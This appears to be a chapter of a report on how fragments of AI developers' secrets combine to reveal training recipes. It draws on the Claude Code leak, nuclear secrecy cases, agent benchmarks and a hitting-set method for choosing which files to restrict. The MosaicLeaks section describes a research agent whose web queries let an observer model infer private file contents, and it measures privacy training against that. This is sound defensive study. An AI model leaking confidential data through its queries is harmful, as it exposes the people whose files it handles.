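In March 2026 Anthropic left nearly 3,000 files publicly accessible, according to Fortune (2026). One was a draft blog post that described an unreleased model, known inside the company as both Mythos and Capybara, as posing unprecedented cybersecurity risks.

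The draft alone revealed the model, its names and the concern about its risks, so the exposure did not depend on combining it with the other files. Anthropic had failed to protect one obviously sensitive document. The draft could still contribute to an aggregation effect later, because it connects two names for the same model. A reader who later finds "Capybara" in a stray log or configuration file would know which model it refers to.

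Days later Anthropic accidentally released the source code of Claude Code, a program that uses its models to write and edit software. Customers download Claude Code from npm, a public registry of software packages. Companies that sell closed software usually scramble the code before publishing it to make it hard for people to read. Version 2.1.88 contained both the scrambled code and a source map, a file that links it to the original. A security researcher, Chaofan Shou, found the map on 31 March and posted about it on X, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026). The map let anyone read about 1,900 files containing more than 512,000 lines of code.

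Anthropic said the release exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials and called it "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach" (The Hacker News, 2026). By the time the company removed the package, people had made more than 40,000 copies of the code on the software-sharing site GitHub, according to *Inside Claude Code*.

The source map resembles the second sheet of paper in the example about the secret digit. Anthropic had already published the scrambled code, so the map was as sensitive as the original source code. It was the only item Anthropic needed to hold back, though a colleague looking at the map alone could have mistaken it for a debugging aid of no interest to outsiders. A rule against publishing source maps would have prevented the leak without anyone having to assess the 1,900 files.

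The source files are better evidence of aggregation. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that they included the agent's architecture, its connections to other tools and its execution logic (roughly, how it decides what to do next). An engineer probably has to read many files to understand how these parts work together. Readers also found signs of unreleased features called Kairos and autoDream, but a single file may be enough to show that such a feature exists.

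This is also the only incident in which readers can check most of their conclusions without the developer's help, because anyone with a copy of the code can trace how the program works and see which files a conclusion depends on. The code doesn't show whether Anthropic will ever release Kairos, or why its engineers chose one design over another.

VentureBeat described the leak as a "literal blueprint" for building a reliable and commercially viable AI agent. It also reported that Claude Code had annualized revenue of $2.5 billion, which gave competitors a reason to read the code. The number of copies shows how widely the code spread, but not whether anyone built a better product with it. NDTV reported that the leak did not include model weights, so a competitor would have to make the design work with a different model. The code might offer hints about training, since a developer has good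 reason to train a model on the tools it will use, but it would not supply the data mixture, the learning rate or the order of the training stages.

Anthropic had kept all of the original code private, even though many of the individual files were probably of little interest. This made sense until the map leaked. Quist's main objection to protecting a compilation does not apply to private source code, because outsiders can't get the parts anywhere else.

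### Files held by suppliers

In all four incidents, the files came from a developer's own systems. Developers also share working material with suppliers, such as companies that hire people to write and grade training examples. One supplier may serve several competing developers.

Suppose a data supplier holds instruction sheets from Larkfield and four of its rivals. All five want lawyers to grade contract reviews, but only Larkfield also orders proofs for the same project. A thief could learn from Larkfield's sheet alone that the company is using proofs, but not that this is unusual. With all five sheets, the thief would see what Larkfield was doing differently and learn that all five developers considered graded contract reviews worth paying for, which would be useful to a sixth company entering the market.

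Larkfield could not assess this risk by reviewing its own files, because some of the files that are revealing in combination belong to its competitors. Checking after a breach would also be hard. To find out whether the stolen sheets revealed more together than its own sheet did alone, Larkfield would have to read the other four, which its competitors would have strong reasons not to share.

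## How much skill and effort does it take to put fragments together?

A thief who took all five instruction sheets from the data supplier would still have to work out what they meant. A rival needs roughly five steps to turn fragments into a recipe: find them, judge which are true and current, link those about the same project, fill the gaps with guesses, and test the result by training a model.

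Larkfield's rival could fail at any of these. It might never see the cluster configuration, or the file might date from an abandoned run. The Heron in the advertisement might be a different project from the Heron in the log. Even with the right links, the three assets don't show which proofs Larkfield uses or how long it trains on them, so the rival's engineers would have to guess. They won't know whether they are right about Larkfield's secret until they train a model on proofs and try it on contracts.

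A rival that is bad at one step can sometimes make up for it at another. In the four-choice recipe, suppose the rival has a clue about each choice, and each clue has an 80 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others. All four are right 41 per cent of the time, so a rival that can afford only one training run succeeds 41 per cent of the time. If that run fails, a richer rival can assume that one clue is wrong and try every alternative to each clue in turn:

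15 + 7 + 3 + 7 = 32 more runs

With the same clues and 33 runs, the rival also succeeds when exactly one clue is wrong. This happens in another 41 per cent of cases and brings the rival's success rate to 82 per cent. Extra compute makes up for unreliable clues, so a rival with little compute needs much more reliable ones.

### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964 the nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, asked two young physicists to design a nuclear weapon without using classified information. The laboratory called the project the Nth Country Experiment, after intelligence analysts' term for whichever state might get the bomb next. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that has obtained and published the surviving records, describes how the experiment worked.

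David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who both had recent doctorates, began in the spring. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. They could read anything in the open literature and use the laboratory's computers for unclassified calculations. They could communicate with their supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody's facial expression would tell them they were on the right track.

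The laboratory expected the work to take a year. The physicists had a first complete design by the end of 1965 and a final draft report in December 1966, after about three person-years of work. The weapon they designed would have been too big for a missile but would have fitted in a lorry. According to Dobson, the Livermore weapons designer James Frank told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, describes the experiment as an official study that concluded there were essentially no secrets left in designing nuclear weapons.

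According to the Nuclear Museum, two reviewers at the time, F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, wrote that Livermore's own detailed calculations disagreed with the design. Those calculations used programs unavailable to the three physicists. Censors have removed so much of the critique that outsiders can't tell how serious the disagreement was. The physicists also reported possible security leaks, both at the laboratory and in the open literature, so their sources may have included some secrets.

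The experiment covered every step except building the weapon, and the project's own cost estimates suggest how much that left out. Producing 50 kilograms of plutonium would have required a 200-megawatt reactor and processing plants, at a typical cost of $60 million, plus about $10 million a year for fuel and several hundred staff. The National Security Archive considers access to such material the biggest barrier to acquiring nuclear weapons.

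The designers thought their bomb was credible without a test, but they saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without one. Training recipes are probably more like the hydrogen bomb, since even developers who know their own recipe completely test changes in small runs first.

The three physicists were also unusually able. When asked at a later briefing whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not. They were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs, and the laboratory had selected its postdoctoral staff for their ability to do independent research. One team's success doesn't show how often less talented teams would fail. Unlike the wartime scientists at Los Alamos, the three also had the advantage of knowing that a bomb was possible.

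When the Department of Energy released the records, it withheld the list of public documents that the physicists had used. The list would spare a reader much of the work of finding and judging those documents. The Larkfield engineer's ticks against forty published papers would help a reader in the same way.

### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979 Howard Morland, a much less qualified freelance writer, took on a harder subject. He explained how a hydrogen bomb works in an article for *The Progressive*, a small political magazine. When officials told the editor, Erwin Knoll, that the article contained secret information, he replied that he was "incredulous" that a writer with Morland's limited background could have found it so easily, according to *The H-Bomb Case*. On 9 March a federal judge, Robert Warren, temporarily blocked publication.

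Eminent physicists disagreed about the article. Morland recalls in his introduction to *The 1979 Bethe - Kidder Correspondence* that the judge relied on a statement by Hans Bethe in favour of censorship, while Ray Kidder, a weapons designer at Livermore, became the star witness for the defence. *The United States vs. The Progressive* reproduces sworn statements from the case. According to one, the basic concept took up only eleven lines of the manuscript. In another, a group of scientists suggested that an independent panel might well find that many competent scientists could reach the same ideas from public documents and ordinary reasoning.

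Others soon published much of the same information. Parker (2009), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*, recounts that physicists at Argonne National Laboratory told a senator in a letter which published sources revealed the secret. The Department of Energy classified their letter, but seven newspapers printed it. Charles Hansen, a private citizen, described the secret in a letter to another senator, and a newspaper printed his letter too. The government then dropped its case, and the magazine published Morland's article in November.

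The case suggests that someone without a physics doctorate can find and link the pieces of a very important secret. But it is weaker evidence than the Nth Country Experiment, because nobody controlled what Morland read or whom he talked to. Babcock and O'Toole reported in *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks* (*Washington Post*, 1979) that Energy Department officials suspected sympathetic scientists at Argonne and Livermore of helping the writers, who insisted they had used only public information. If the officials were right, a few words from an expert could have saved Morland most of the work of judging his sources.

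By going to court, the government also told Morland's readers that his article was close enough to the truth to be worth suppressing, which they could not have learned from the article itself. The Livermore committee had put everything in writing to avoid giving a much smaller hint. A company that demands the removal of a blog post guessing at its training methods likewise risks confirming the guesses.

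The article explained a concept, but a country that wanted the weapon would still have had to engineer, build and test it. Neither nuclear case therefore shows how hard it is to turn a correct description into a working device. In AI, researchers can test that step cheaply.

### From a description to a working result

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) measured how well AI agents could reproduce known improvements in training. It used a public competition in which entrants train a small language model, a version of GPT-2, to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 processors. Between June 2024 and May 2025, competitors cut the time from 45 minutes to under three over 21 successive records.

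Each of the benchmark's 19 tasks starts from the code for one record and asks the agent to match the next. An agent may get no help, or one or more of three hints about what the competitors changed: pseudocode (an outline of the program in near-English), a description in prose, or a short imitation of a research paper. The score is the share of the improvement that the agent recovers:

share recovered = (old time − agent's time) ÷ (old time − new record time)

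If a record fell from ten minutes to eight and the agent managed nine, the agent would score 50 per cent. The human competitors score 100 per cent by definition.

The team tried four models, each with five methods of searching for a solution. Without hints, no combination averaged more than 20 per cent. The table shows the range of average scores across the five methods for two of the models.

| Hints | OpenAI's o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
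|---|---|---|
| Pseudocode | 40–43% | 7–20% |
| Prose description | 16–26% | 6–10% |
| Short paper | 12–25% | 9–20% |
| Pseudocode and prose | 27–38% | 20–28% |
| All three | 24–46% | 24–41% |

The hints helped R1 more together than separately. With one hint it generally did worse than with none, apparently because it attempted complicated changes and produced faulty code, but with all three it scored well above its result without hints. This is a measured case of superadditivity, but not quite a mosaic effect, because the three hints describe the same change in different ways. The extra hints probably made the change easier to understand rather than supplying a missing piece.

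More information did not always help. o3-mini did worse with all three hints than with pseudocode alone under four of the five search methods. One record depended on a software tool that the models might not have seen in training, so the team added an explanation of the tool to the hints. The average score on that record fell from 10 to 6 per cent for o3-mini and from 9 to 7 per cent for R1.

Errors also accumulated. In a separate trial, o3-mini had all three hints but had to build each improvement on its own earlier code. It recovered about 60 per cent of the first improvement, about 20 per cent of the second and none of the third. When it started the second step from the competitors' real code, it recovered about 60 per cent of that improvement. A rival working through a long recipe from descriptions could get stuck in the same way, and a single working script from the middle of the sequence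 might help it more than several further descriptions.

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) was a broader test, in which agents had to understand 20 prominent papers from a 2024 machine-learning conference, write the code from scratch and run the experiments to replicate the results. The team divided the work into 8,316 separately graded tasks, using marking schemes developed with the papers' authors. The best agent, built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0 per cent on average. The models did not outperform leading machine-learning PhDs who attempted some of the papers.

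All these models date from early 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably do much better. Some of the speedrun records may also have been in the models' training data, which would have inflated their scores.

Both benchmarks leave out most of the work of assembly. The agents received information that was true, relevant and already in one place, so they didn't have to find, judge or link anything. They still recovered less than half of what the humans achieved, which shows that in 2025 an agent with a good description was still far from a working result. Each test also took unusually little computing time. At the record pace, one speedrun takes less than half a processor-hour, compared with about 221,000 for SmolLM3, so an agent could try up to 20 solutions in less than a day.

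### Linking scattered details

Work on anonymous accounts suggests that language models are much better at linking details than at rebuilding results. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) reports that models can match pseudonymous accounts to real people, or to each other, more successfully than older methods. The attack needs only publicly available models and ordinary APIs, and each small detail a person posts makes it more likely to succeed. The researchers doubt that AI companies could block it, because it consists of summarising, searching and ranking, each of which looks harmless on its own.

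Matching an account to a person is easier than reconstructing a recipe, because the answer is one of a limited number of people and a correct match usually explains many details at once. Someone trying to identify the Heron project would have no list of possible secrets to choose from. But the same account-matching methods could help a rival work out that two anonymous forum accounts belong to Larkfield engineers, and their posts would then be fragments worth collecting.

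*MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) studies fragments that companies may not realise they are producing. A research agent that answers questions from both private files and the web has to send search queries to an outside service. Each query may look harmless, but someone who sees them all may be able to infer what is in the files.

In one example, an agent working for a shop, Lee's Market, searches twice for the growth in the shop's online traffic in 2020. It finds the answer, 15 per cent, in a private file. The next question depends on that figure, so the agent searches the web for the year in which Instagram's content share was 15 per cent. An observer can guess that 15 per cent was the answer to the earlier searches, and therefore that Lee's online traffic grew by that amount.

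The researchers built 1,001 such chains of questions from public web pages and the invented files of three companies. A language model played the observer and saw only the queries. The researchers counted a leak if the observer could at least partly answer questions about the private files, or if it made at least partly correct claims about them without being asked. They then trained a small agent in two ways, one that rewarded it only for doing the task well and another that also penalised it for queries that a separate model judged to be revealing.

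| Agent | Chains fully solved | Chains that leaked | Same 100 chains, observer StepFun-3.5-Flash | Same 100 chains, observer Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.7% | 34.0% | 38.3% | 52.0% |
| Trained for the task only | 59.3% | 51.8% | 49.7% | 75.7% |
| Trained for the task and privacy | 58.1% | 6.5% | 7.3% | 14.3% |

The first version of the paper reported that privacy training reduced leakage from 34.0 to 9.9 per cent, and the current version reports a fall to 6.5 per cent. Telling the untrained agent to be careful reduced leakage only to 25.5 per cent, mostly because the agent made fewer searches.

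The last two columns matter most for a developer deciding what is safe to release. Opus and StepFun read the same queries. They did about equally well when asked specific questions about the untrained agent's files, at 18 and 19 per cent of chains. When they had to decide for themselves what the queries revealed, Opus made correct claims about 23 per cent of chains, compared with 12 per cent for StepFun. Part of the gap may come from marking, because each model judged its own answers. If the rest is real, fragments that seem safe today could become revealing when a better model reads them, and by then the developer can't take them back.

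The privacy-trained agent mostly avoided giving observers a way to link its queries. Training cut the share of its web queries that named the company from 42.9 to 16.8 per cent. A simple filter that deleted the company's name, and any other names the agent had seen in private files, had a similar effect. It reduced the untrained agent's leakage from 34.0 to 11.6 per cent, and the agent solved as many chains as before. The name Heron links Larkfield's three assets in the same way. If each had used a different project name, the rival would have had much less reason to read them together.

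The 34 per cent includes leaks from single queries, so it doesn't measure the mosaic effect alone. When Gurung and colleagues penalised only what each batch of queries revealed by itself, leakage fell to 15.1 per cent. Penalising only what batches revealed in combination brought it to 14.5 per cent, and the full method, which penalised both, brought it to 6.5 per cent. Combinations therefore probably matter, but the experiment can't completely separate the two kinds of leak because a single batch can contain several queries.

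The observer also had an easier job than a real one would. It saw every query for one task, in order, with nothing else mixed in, while a real search company would see thousands of unrelated queries. The researchers describe this setup as a stress test close to an upper bound. StepFun also wrote the list of private facts, and nobody checked whether each one was sensitive.

### Why assembly may stay hard

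When Frank introduced the Nth Country briefings, he recalled a common post-war belief that someone could pass the secret of the atomic bomb to another country "on a few pieces of paper". He accepted that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but said most technical people would consider knowledge and understanding much harder to transfer. The National Security Archive connects his remark to tacit knowledge, the skills people learn through practice and by working with others who have them. Shaping an explosion so that it compresses a metal sphere is one example, and recognising from a graph that a large training run is about to fail may be another.

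This objection is stronger for bombs than for software. A blueprint is useless without a skilled machinist, but a copied training script will run on any suitable machine, and it contains details its author never thought to explain. The speedrun results are consistent with this: o3-mini recovered about twice as much from pseudocode as from prose. A rival can also hire people who already have the skill, though Ding had both experience and documents and never built a product from them.

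Rivals can also follow false leads, as the teams that tried to reproduce o1 may have done with tree search. The task gets harder as the number of details grows. A rival that needs 20 details and has a 90 per cent chance of being right about each will get all 20 right only 12 per cent of the time. But many settings hardly affect the result, so a rival can often get several wrong and still train a good model.

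A rival with the complete recipe still needs compute, data and engineers, but it may need less compute over time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that continued, a test that costs $8 million today would cost $1 million in two years, provided the rival kept up with improvements in method. By then the stolen recipe would be two years old, and the rival might find something better in the published literature.

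Different steps therefore limit different adversaries. Another frontier developer already has the compute, the engineers and much of the tacit knowledge, so its main difficulty is learning which idea to try. A few fragments that point to practice on proofs could be enough to show it. A small company or a criminal group could probably collect and link the same fragments with an ordinary language model but couldn't afford to test them at scale. A government can buy compute and hire engineers, but building a team with the right experience may take years. Assembly is probably easiest for the rivals already closest to Larkfield, which are also the most likely to profit from a lead of a few months.

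### Rebuilding a frontier recipe

No one in these experiments had to rebuild a current frontier recipe from real fragments. The Livermore physicists worked from open literature on a two-decade-old weapon. The speedrunning agents received accurate hints about a very small model, and the observer in MosaicLeaks was looking for single facts in invented files. Together, the results give a rough idea of which steps are hard, but not the probability that a rival with Larkfield's three assets would succeed.

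A developer could run a better test on itself. It could give a team of outside engineers only the low-tier assets from a model it has finished training, and ask them to write down the recipe. Good engineers can guess much of any recipe, so a second team would get the same time and compute but only public literature. If the first team got 70 per cent of the important choices right and the second got 65, the fragments would have added little. Both teams should communicate in writing, as at Livermore, and the developer could test their recipes in small training runs to see whether the wrong guesses mattered.

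The result would be sensitive, because a detailed account of how the first team succeeded would show a rival which fragments to look for. Livermore therefore treated only two facts about its experiment as unclassified: that the physicists had used only unclassified sources, and that they had succeeded.

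## Which items should be moved to a higher tier?

A test like that could show a developer which fragments are dangerous together, but someone would still have to decide which to move to a higher tier. The keystone principle requires moving at least one but doesn't specify which one.

A revealing set is a smallest group of assets that together disclose a protected fact. The fact stays hidden from a rival that lacks any one of them, so upgrading a single member is enough to break the set. When sets overlap, one upgrade can break several, and the cheapest plan is harder to see. The procedure has four steps:

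1. Write down the facts to protect.
2. List the revealing sets for each fact.
3. Estimate what it would cost to upgrade each item.
4. Upgrade the cheapest group of items that includes at least one member of every set.

### An example with eight items

Suppose Larkfield has eight items in its lowest tier. Each has a disruption score, in arbitrary units, for how much work restricting it would disrupt. Few people need the invoices, for example, but every engineer uses the launch scripts, which start training runs.

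| Number | Item | Cost of upgrading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tokenizer | Already public, so Larkfield can't upgrade it |
| 2 | Job advertisements | 2 |
| 3 | Cluster configuration | 3 |
| 4 | Training logs | 5 |
| 5 | Evaluation tables | 3 |
| 6 | Supplier invoices | 1 |
| 7 | Launch scripts | 6 |
| 8 | Unpublished paper on a new optimiser | 3 |

Larkfield's experts list five revealing sets.

| Set | Members | What they reveal together |
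|---|---|---|
| {4, 7} | Training logs, launch scripts | Which settings worked |
| {4, 8} | Training logs, optimiser paper | That the main model uses the new optimiser |
| {3, 7} | Cluster configuration, launch scripts | The batch size and the amount of training text |
| {1, 2, 6} | Tokenizer, job advertisements, invoices | A plan to train on Japanese contracts |
| {5, 6, 8} | Evaluation tables, invoices, optimiser paper | How much computing the optimiser saves |

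Larkfield can break every revealing set at the lowest possible cost, 9, by upgrading the training logs for 5, the cluster configuration for 3 and the invoices for 1. Upgrading the logs breaks every pair but one, upgrading the cluster configuration breaks that pair, and upgrading the invoices breaks both larger sets. If Larkfield left the logs where they are, it would have to upgrade both the launch scripts and the optimiser paper, because each forms a revealing pair with the logs. That would cost 9 and break every set except the one with the tokenizer, which upgrading the invoices would break for 1 more, making 10. Upgrading all seven items would cost 23.

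The invoices belong in the plan because they are easy to restrict and appear in two sets. A security manager who ranked the items by how sensitive each one looked would probably put them near the bottom.

Now suppose a red team, a group the company asks to act as a rival, finds another set, {2, 5}. The job advertisements mention proofs and the evaluation tables show Heron improving at contract review, so a rival could guess Larkfield's finding without seeing the cluster configuration. The plan so far leaves both items in the lowest tier. Upgrading the advertisements too, perhaps by removing the word "Heron" from the public version and restricting the original, brings the total to 11.

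Larkfield could instead upgrade the advertisements, the launch scripts and the optimiser paper, and leave the logs, the configuration and the invoices in their current tiers. This plan also costs 11, and no plan costs less. Both plans require upgrading the advertisements.

The choice between the two plans depends on whether Larkfield worries more about combinations the experts have missed or about a leak of the training logs. The plan that moves the logs leaves four items in the lowest tier, and a rival could combine two or more of them in 11 ways. The plan that moves the scripts leaves five items, which a rival could combine in 26 ways, so it is more exposed to any set the experts have missed. However, it does not depend on keeping the logs secret, whereas the plan that moves the logs leaves the launch scripts and the optimiser paper in the lowest tier, and either one would reveal a protected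 fact to anyone who had the leaked logs.

Larkfield could protect against a single leak by upgrading at least two members of every set. In this example that means upgrading all seven items, because four of the six sets are pairs, and the set with the tokenizer has only two members Larkfield can restrict.

### Finding the cheapest plan

Mathematicians call this the minimum-cost hitting set problem, because the plan has to "hit" every set by including at least one of its items. With seven items, there are 2⁷ = 128 possible plans, few enough to check by hand. With 30 items there are about a billion, which a computer can still check. With 100 there are about 10³⁰, which is too many. Some methods avoid checking most of the plans, but no known method is fast for every large problem.

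A greedy method gives a reasonable answer quickly. At each step, it upgrades the item with the highest value of

sets newly broken ÷ cost of upgrading

In the original example, the greedy method moves the invoices up first, because this breaks two sets at a cost of 1. It moves the logs next, which breaks two more sets at a cost of 5. That is 0.4 sets per unit of cost, compared with 0.33 for the scripts, the configuration and the paper. The only set left is then the pair of configuration and scripts, and the method moves the configuration because it has the lower cost. This is the best plan, with a total cost of 9.

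The greedy method doesn't always find the lowest-cost set of upgrades. Suppose upgrading the cluster configuration costs 5 instead of 3. The method still chooses the invoices, the logs and the configuration, at a total cost of 11, but upgrading the invoices, the scripts and the paper would cost only 10. The mistake was choosing the logs, which looked like good value but left a pair that was expensive to break.

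If no item appears in more than two sets, the greedy plan costs at most one and a half times as much as the cheapest plan. If some item appears in 100 sets, the limit is about 5.2 times. A developer unsure of its cost estimates may not care whether a plan costs 10 or 11, but it should try several estimates and see which items stay in the plan.

A company with thousands of files can also make the problem smaller by treating similar files as one item, as Larkfield does with its training logs. But it then has to restrict the whole group, including files that reveal nothing.

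### Database research on minimal upgrading

Database researchers developed these ideas in the 1980s and 1990s while designing systems to hold information at several levels of secrecy. Su and Ozsoyoglu (1991), in *Controlling FD and MVD Inferences in Multilevel Relational Database Systems*, give the example of a company where everyone of the same rank earns the same salary. Ranks are Secret and salaries are Top Secret. An employee who can see the ranks and knows their own salary can work out the salary of every colleague of the same rank. The company could prevent this by making ranks Top Secret too.

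Su and Ozsoyoglu measure the loss of usefulness from each upgrade. Each column of a table has a weight at each level of secrecy, based on how important it is and how people use it, and the weight never rises as the level goes up. In one example, a column's weight falls from 6 at its original level to 3 at a higher one, so upgrading it means a loss of 3. This is a sensible way for Larkfield to assess its own upgrades, since restricted launch scripts would still be useful to the engineers who kept access.

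They proved that finding the cheapest upgrade is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Their proof turns any hitting set problem into a problem about database columns, so a fast method for the columns would also solve every hitting set problem quickly.

Su and Ozsoyoglu nevertheless recommended an exact search, because they presumed that most real databases would have few columns and few inferences to block. Their algorithm chooses one member from each set, adds up the cost, and tries the next choice. For Larkfield's original five sets, there are

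2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 48 choices

The tokenizer doesn't count because Larkfield can't upgrade it. The search drops a choice as soon as its cost reaches that of the best plan found so far. For example, once it has found the plan that costs 9, it can drop any choice that includes both the logs and the scripts, which together cost 11.

Su and Ozsoyoglu also proved a result that reduces the work of listing inferences. Inferences can form chains. For example, invoices might reveal the number of processors, which together with a launch script reveals the cost of a training run. The number of such chains can grow exponentially with the number of steps, but every chain is safe if every single step is safe. A step is safe if at least one of its inputs is at least as secret as its conclusion. Experts can therefore list single steps instead of whole chains, as long as they also assign a tier to intermediate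 conclusions, such as the number of processors.

Finding a plan with no unnecessary upgrades is easier than finding the cheapest plan. In the original example, upgrading the invoices, scripts and paper is such a plan, since moving any of the three back down would expose a fact, but it costs 10 instead of 9. Dawson, De Capitani di Vimercati and colleagues (1999), in *Minimal Data Upgrading to Prevent Inference and Association Attacks*, looked for ways to block inferences without overclassifying data. According to a machine-written summary of the paper, their method's running time grows at most with the square of the problem's size, though one variant of the problem is much harder.

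Ashby and colleagues describe a similar method by Lin, with an example of ten items and four revealing sets: {A, B, C}, {A, C, F}, {D, F, Y, Z} and {E, F, G, H}. Restricting A and F breaks all four sets, as does restricting C and F or B and F. Lin left the choice to the owner of the data, who might instead want everyone to have A and F and so restrict the other eight items. But if restricting A or F carries a large penalty, a search for the plan with the lowest total penalty shows that restricting C, D and E can be enough, so the other five of those eight can stay available.

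With more than two tiers, planners also have to decide how far to move each item. Suppose A and B together reveal a middle-tier fact, and adding C reveals a top-tier one. Moving B to the middle tier hides both facts from people with access only to the lowest tier, but people with middle-tier access can still read all three items, so at least one of the three has to move to the top tier.

When the danger comes from the link between items, a developer may be able to restrict the link and leave the items in their current tiers. Ashby and colleagues recommend storing the link separately at a higher level. In their example, the names of a company's projects and clients stay in the lower levels, and only the table matching clients to projects is highly classified. Larkfield could use different names for Heron in its advertisements, cluster files and logs, and restrict the list that matches them.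 This would fail if anything else in the files connected the names, such as a distinctive number of processors or the same engineer's name.

### Where the method fails

The procedure breaks only the sets that someone has listed. Ashby and colleagues point out that there can be very many possible inferences and that nobody can anticipate them all. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues doubt that AI developers can rely on protecting a few "crown jewels", because the most important insights are often easy to share. A plan that upgrades only four items is open to the same objection, although those items are at least chosen for what they reveal in combination.

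Listing too many members in a set can be as harmful as missing the set. Suppose the evaluation tables and the optimiser paper are enough to show how much computing the optimiser saves, and an expert added the invoices out of caution. The plan with the logs moves the invoices to a higher tier but leaves the tables and the paper where they are, so together they would still reveal the saving. Larkfield would have the same problem if a supplier had already told the rival what Larkfield bought, because restricting the invoices would then hide nothing from the rival.

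Ashby and colleagues warn that real adversaries use common sense and specialist knowledge from elsewhere as well as what is in the database. Many database researchers assumed that an adversary could use only the database. A developer can account for outside knowledge by adding what an adversary is likely to know to the list, as an item that, like the tokenizer, can't be moved to a higher tier.

If every item in a set is already public, no plan can stop people from combining them. Even a careful organisation can end up in this position, because, as Ashby and colleagues note, law or national policy sometimes requires it to publish particular data. Larkfield can avoid confirming the inference, but it should stop spending resources on hiding a fact that a rival can already work out. If the fact still matters, Larkfield may have to change its plans, for instance by not counting on a head start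 with Japanese contracts.

Restricting an item can also fail, less obviously, when other items can substitute for it. Ashby and colleagues describe a list of US Army units that is classified as a whole, although information about each unit is unclassified. If the purpose is to hide the Army's fighting strength, removing the combat units may not be enough, because someone might be able to estimate that strength from the communications units. In a more abstract example from Su and Ozsoyoglu, columns A, C and D together reveal B, and C alone reveals A. Restricting A would not protect B, because anyone with C and D could work out A from C, and then B.

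Suppose Larkfield also has a dashboard with the same numbers as its training logs, and restricting the dashboard would cost 2. Like the logs, the dashboard forms revealing pairs with the launch scripts and the optimiser paper. The plan that restricts the logs must now also restrict the dashboard, which raises its cost to 13. The plan that restricts the scripts still costs 11 because it already breaks both new pairs.

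People can be substitutes too, since an engineer who remembers restricted logs could still reveal what they contain. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that participants in their study considered threats involving people highly feasible for attackers at every level of capability. If someone's knowledge could replace a file, the list should include that knowledge as an asset, along with the drawbacks of restricting what that person may discuss.

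For quantity effects, the list of revealing sets becomes too long to manage. The plant with 52 weekly shipping records, any 40 of which reveal its output, has about 206 billion such sets. Nobody needs to list them, because moving up the 13 records that are least burdensome to upgrade leaves only 39 in the lower tier, too few to reveal the output. Ashby and colleagues describe this approach and note that some people lose access to individual records they could safely have used. A developer should handle quantity effects by counting records and keep the hitting set method for associations.

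Moving an item to a higher tier can also reveal information. Ashby and colleagues list the disappearance of data as a clue that an adversary can use. If the optimiser paper disappears from a shared folder a week before the conference deadline, everyone who had access will suspect that the optimiser works.

### How to find the revealing sets

Before looking for sets, a developer needs to state each protected fact precisely. Ashby and colleagues ask what an intelligence agency is trying to hide by classifying its telephone book. It could be the total number of staff, the size of a particular division, or the identity of people with special skills. Different sets of items would reveal each of these facts. "Heron's training method" is similarly vague, but an expert could say which files would reveal that "practice on proofs improves contract review".

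Someone also has to decide how much a set must reveal before it counts. Ashby and colleagues describe a measure by Denning and Morgenstern that compares uncertainty before and after an adversary sees the items:

share of uncertainty removed = (uncertainty before − uncertainty after) ÷ uncertainty before

Uncertainty here means the number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify the right combination. The four-choice recipe had 4,096 possible combinations, so identifying the right one takes 12 questions. Learning the data mixture leaves 256 combinations, or 8 questions, which removes 33 per cent of the uncertainty. Learning the schedule as well leaves 32 combinations, or 5 questions, which brings the total removed to 58 per cent. A cut-off of 45 per cent would select exactly the four pairs that brought the search within the rival's budget of 100 runs.

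Real uncertainty is much harder to measure, and the formula ignores the effort an inference takes. Denning and Morgenstern gave the example of an encrypted message. An adversary can in principle nearly always recover the original by trying every key, but this usually takes too long to matter. For most facts, an expert's judgement that a rival could save at least a month of work is probably more useful than a percentage.

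Experts and red teams can search for sets in opposite directions. Ashby and colleagues describe Morgenstern's distinction between backward reasoning, which goes from a secret to everything that contributes to it, and forward reasoning, which goes from some starting data to everything that someone could infer from it. Experts who know the recipe can reason backward. A red team can reason forward from a pile of low-tier items, ideally without knowing what Larkfield is trying to hide.

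The experts should work separately at first, so that one confident colleague doesn't set the list for everyone. Larkfield could ask each of them which files they would want if they had forgotten the secret and joined a rival. For each set they name, they should imagine removing one item at a time. If the remaining items would still reveal the secret, the removed item doesn't belong in the set.

It also helps to record how strong each inference is. Ashby and colleagues report that researchers at SRI distinguished between inferences that follow from the data alone, those that also need an assumption, and those that only make the secret more likely. Larkfield should list any assumption as part of the set. If the inference about Japanese contracts works only for someone who knows that a certain supplier sells legal translations, the supplier's catalogue is another item in the set, and it is probably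 public.

Software can suggest sets of items for people to check. Ashby and colleagues describe one method that represents data as a network and looks for different routes between the same two points. For instance, a restricted table might link a client to a project, while unrestricted data links the client to an employee and the employee to the project. This method finds simple chains but misses more complex inferences. At Larkfield, a program could start with files that mention the same project, person or date.

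Using two independent red teams gives a rough idea of how much the search has missed. Suppose one team finds 12 revealing sets, the other finds 10, and 6 are the same. The second team found half of the first team's sets, so perhaps it found half of all the sets that exist. That would make

12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20 sets

The teams found 16 different sets between them, so about four would be missing. The true number missing is probably higher, because both teams are likely to notice the obvious sets and overlook the obscure ones.

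Like the Department of Energy's classification guides, the finished list needs protection, so most employees should learn only which items have moved to a higher tier. They will sometimes ask why the invoices are restricted, and the security team will have to refuse to explain.

### When to review the list

The best time to choose these items is before the project has left many traces. According to *Classification of Compilations of Information*, officials should ideally identify the parts that need protection when they first write a programme's classification guidance. For Larkfield, that means choosing them before it advertises for the Heron team, while the advertisement is still easy to change.

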